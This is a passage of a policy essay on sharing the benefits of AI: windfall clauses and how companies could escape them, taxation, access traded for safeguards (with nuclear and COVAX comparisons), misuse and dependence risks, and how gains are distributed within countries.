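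No company that mainly develops AI is close to owing anything, because the first payment is due only when yearly profit passes $120 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and in September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Even if all of that revenue were profit, neither company would owe anything. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising. If the clause counted all its profits, Alphabet would owe 1% of the $12 billion above the threshold, or $120 million. The clause therefore has to define which profits come from AI, and a company with many businesses could argue about that for years.

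The low odds of earning such large profits might also persuade a company to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million in 2019, only somewhat more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Discounting at exactly 10% a year gives closer to $1 billion. A company that leads the industry today would expect a higher cost, so the best time to ask may already be passing.

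A company could escape most of the payment by splitting itself up. If the company in the table became two equal ones, each would earn 1% of world output and owe $10.8 billion. Together they would pay $21.6 billion instead of $250.8 billion. Total payments would also be lower if several competitors shared the market, although strong competition might also lower prices for customers. A clause could add up the profits of related companies, but it could not do the same for independent competitors.

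Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this may be better overall, since voters can hold a government to account for how it spends the money, but their main objection is that a tax usually benefits the country that collects it. If OpenAI became that profitable, the US government would face strong pressure to spend the revenue on Americans, and a worker in Dhaka who had lost her job to an OpenAI model could not vote in an American election. A windfall clause could send money abroad without waiting for Congress, but a company would have to sign it and then honor it, and OpenAI's abandoned cap on returns is a discouraging precedent. A tax treaty that reserved part of the revenue for other countries would be more binding than a clause but much harder to negotiate.

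### Access in return for safeguards

Benefits could also be offered in exchange for safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. Kenya, for example, might get guaranteed access to models and time at a regional computing centre. In return, it would require its data centres to know who their customers are, report serious incidents and protect any model weights they hold. Both sides could gain, because the safeguards would be a small burden on Kenya and would remove a place where someone might hide a dangerous project.

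The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange of inspections for help with peaceful technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is one reason there are so few, along with American promises of protection and the cost of building a bomb.

The nuclear record has several warnings for AI. India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to sell India civil nuclear technology even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted its members' duties. North Korea joined, built up its nuclear programme and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Countries that kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons also complain that the nuclear powers have not disarmed, although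 the treaty commits them to work towards it. A bargain over AI would need checks on how recipients use what they get, and the leading countries would have to accept limits of their own.

Vaccine sharing during the Covid-19 pandemic shows how a promise of access can fail when supplies are short. COVAX, a joint purchasing scheme set up in 2020, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers, and India, where COVAX had ordered many of its doses, restricted exports during its own outbreak in 2021. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed in 2023, and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, estimates that it prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries.

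Unlike a vaccine dose, a model can serve many people, but the chips that run it can be in short supply. In a shortage, a developer would probably serve its largest American customers before a subsidised health service in Malawi. An agreement could reserve computing power in advance, preferably in several countries so that no single government could block access.

A bargain could also make the race between leading developers less dangerous. In the race model described earlier, disaster becomes less likely when teams mind losing less, and a loser that gets a share of the winner's gains should mind less. The effect is much smaller, though, if each team knows its own capability. The loser also has to believe that the winner will share its gains, which is doubtful if the winner can dominate everyone else.

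### Danger and dependence

Critics of benefit sharing fear that it will spread dangerous abilities. A model that helps a laboratory in Lagos design a medicine might also help someone design a pathogen, and more users mean more chances of misuse. Sharing technology could also intensify the race, because a country too far behind to compete may try once it has better chips and algorithms.

Most forms of sharing are much less dangerous than that. Cash adds no capability by itself, though a government could spend it on chips. Fibre-optic cables, power lines and courses for nurses have little to do with frontier models. Online access lets a developer watch for misuse and refuse requests, which publishing the weights does not. The objection is therefore a convincing reason not to give away the most capable models or large amounts of uncontrolled computing power, but a poor reason to refuse a country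 a diagnostic tool.

The other worry is dependence. If another country's tax office runs on an American model, the US government could threaten to cut off the service in order to win a vote at the UN. Dennis and colleagues also describe a less obvious form of pressure, in which a leading country restricts a technology that would have spread through trade, then offers to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. Even reasonable safeguards limit what a recipient may do with its own data centre.

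This tension probably has no complete solution, since a supplier that can never withdraw a benefit can't use it to enforce an agreement. But the rules can require a panel that includes recipient countries to find a violation before anyone loses access, which would make it harder for the supplier to use the benefit to press unrelated demands. Recipients can also protect themselves by using two suppliers and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. A government that found the conditions too strict might turn to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives other suppliers some reason to keep their own conditions reasonable.

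### Who gains inside a country

A fund might give a call-centre company in Manila cheap access to a frontier model, and the company might then replace 500 of its 1,000 staff. The fund could report a success, because a developing country would have adopted AI and its output per worker would have risen. The owners and some customers would be better off, but the 500 people would not. Dennis and colleagues cite research that attributes more than half of the change in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2020 to automation. They also warn that AI could take away poorer countries' current advantage in labour-intensive work.

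Better access alone would also favour people who are already ahead. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12% in rural areas. Women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. An AI tutor delivered by smartphone would miss most rural children, but one on a shared school computer could reach them if the school had power and a connection.

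Cash is more flexible, and it can go straight to a poor household's phone or bank account. But an outside body that sent large sums directly to citizens would be making decisions their government would normally make. If the money goes through the government, officials may keep some of it or favour their supporters. Donors could use an existing national payment scheme where one works well, publish how much each district should get, and pay independent auditors to ask households how much they received. Where the government is corrupt, direct payments seem the better choice, even if ministers object.

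Workers who lose their jobs may need different help than the very poor do. Someone who loses a job in Manila could use a year of partial pay and a course that leads to real vacancies, and a tax on the companies that saved on wages could help pay for both. Workers in rich countries will need similar help, but their governments can already afford it. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow windfall money to support displaced workers anywhere. That may win political support in the countries where the companies are based, but each dollar spent there would do less for the poorest people. Whoever runs a fund should decide how to split the money between displaced workers and the very poor before it arrives, because otherwise the groups with the most influence will decide.
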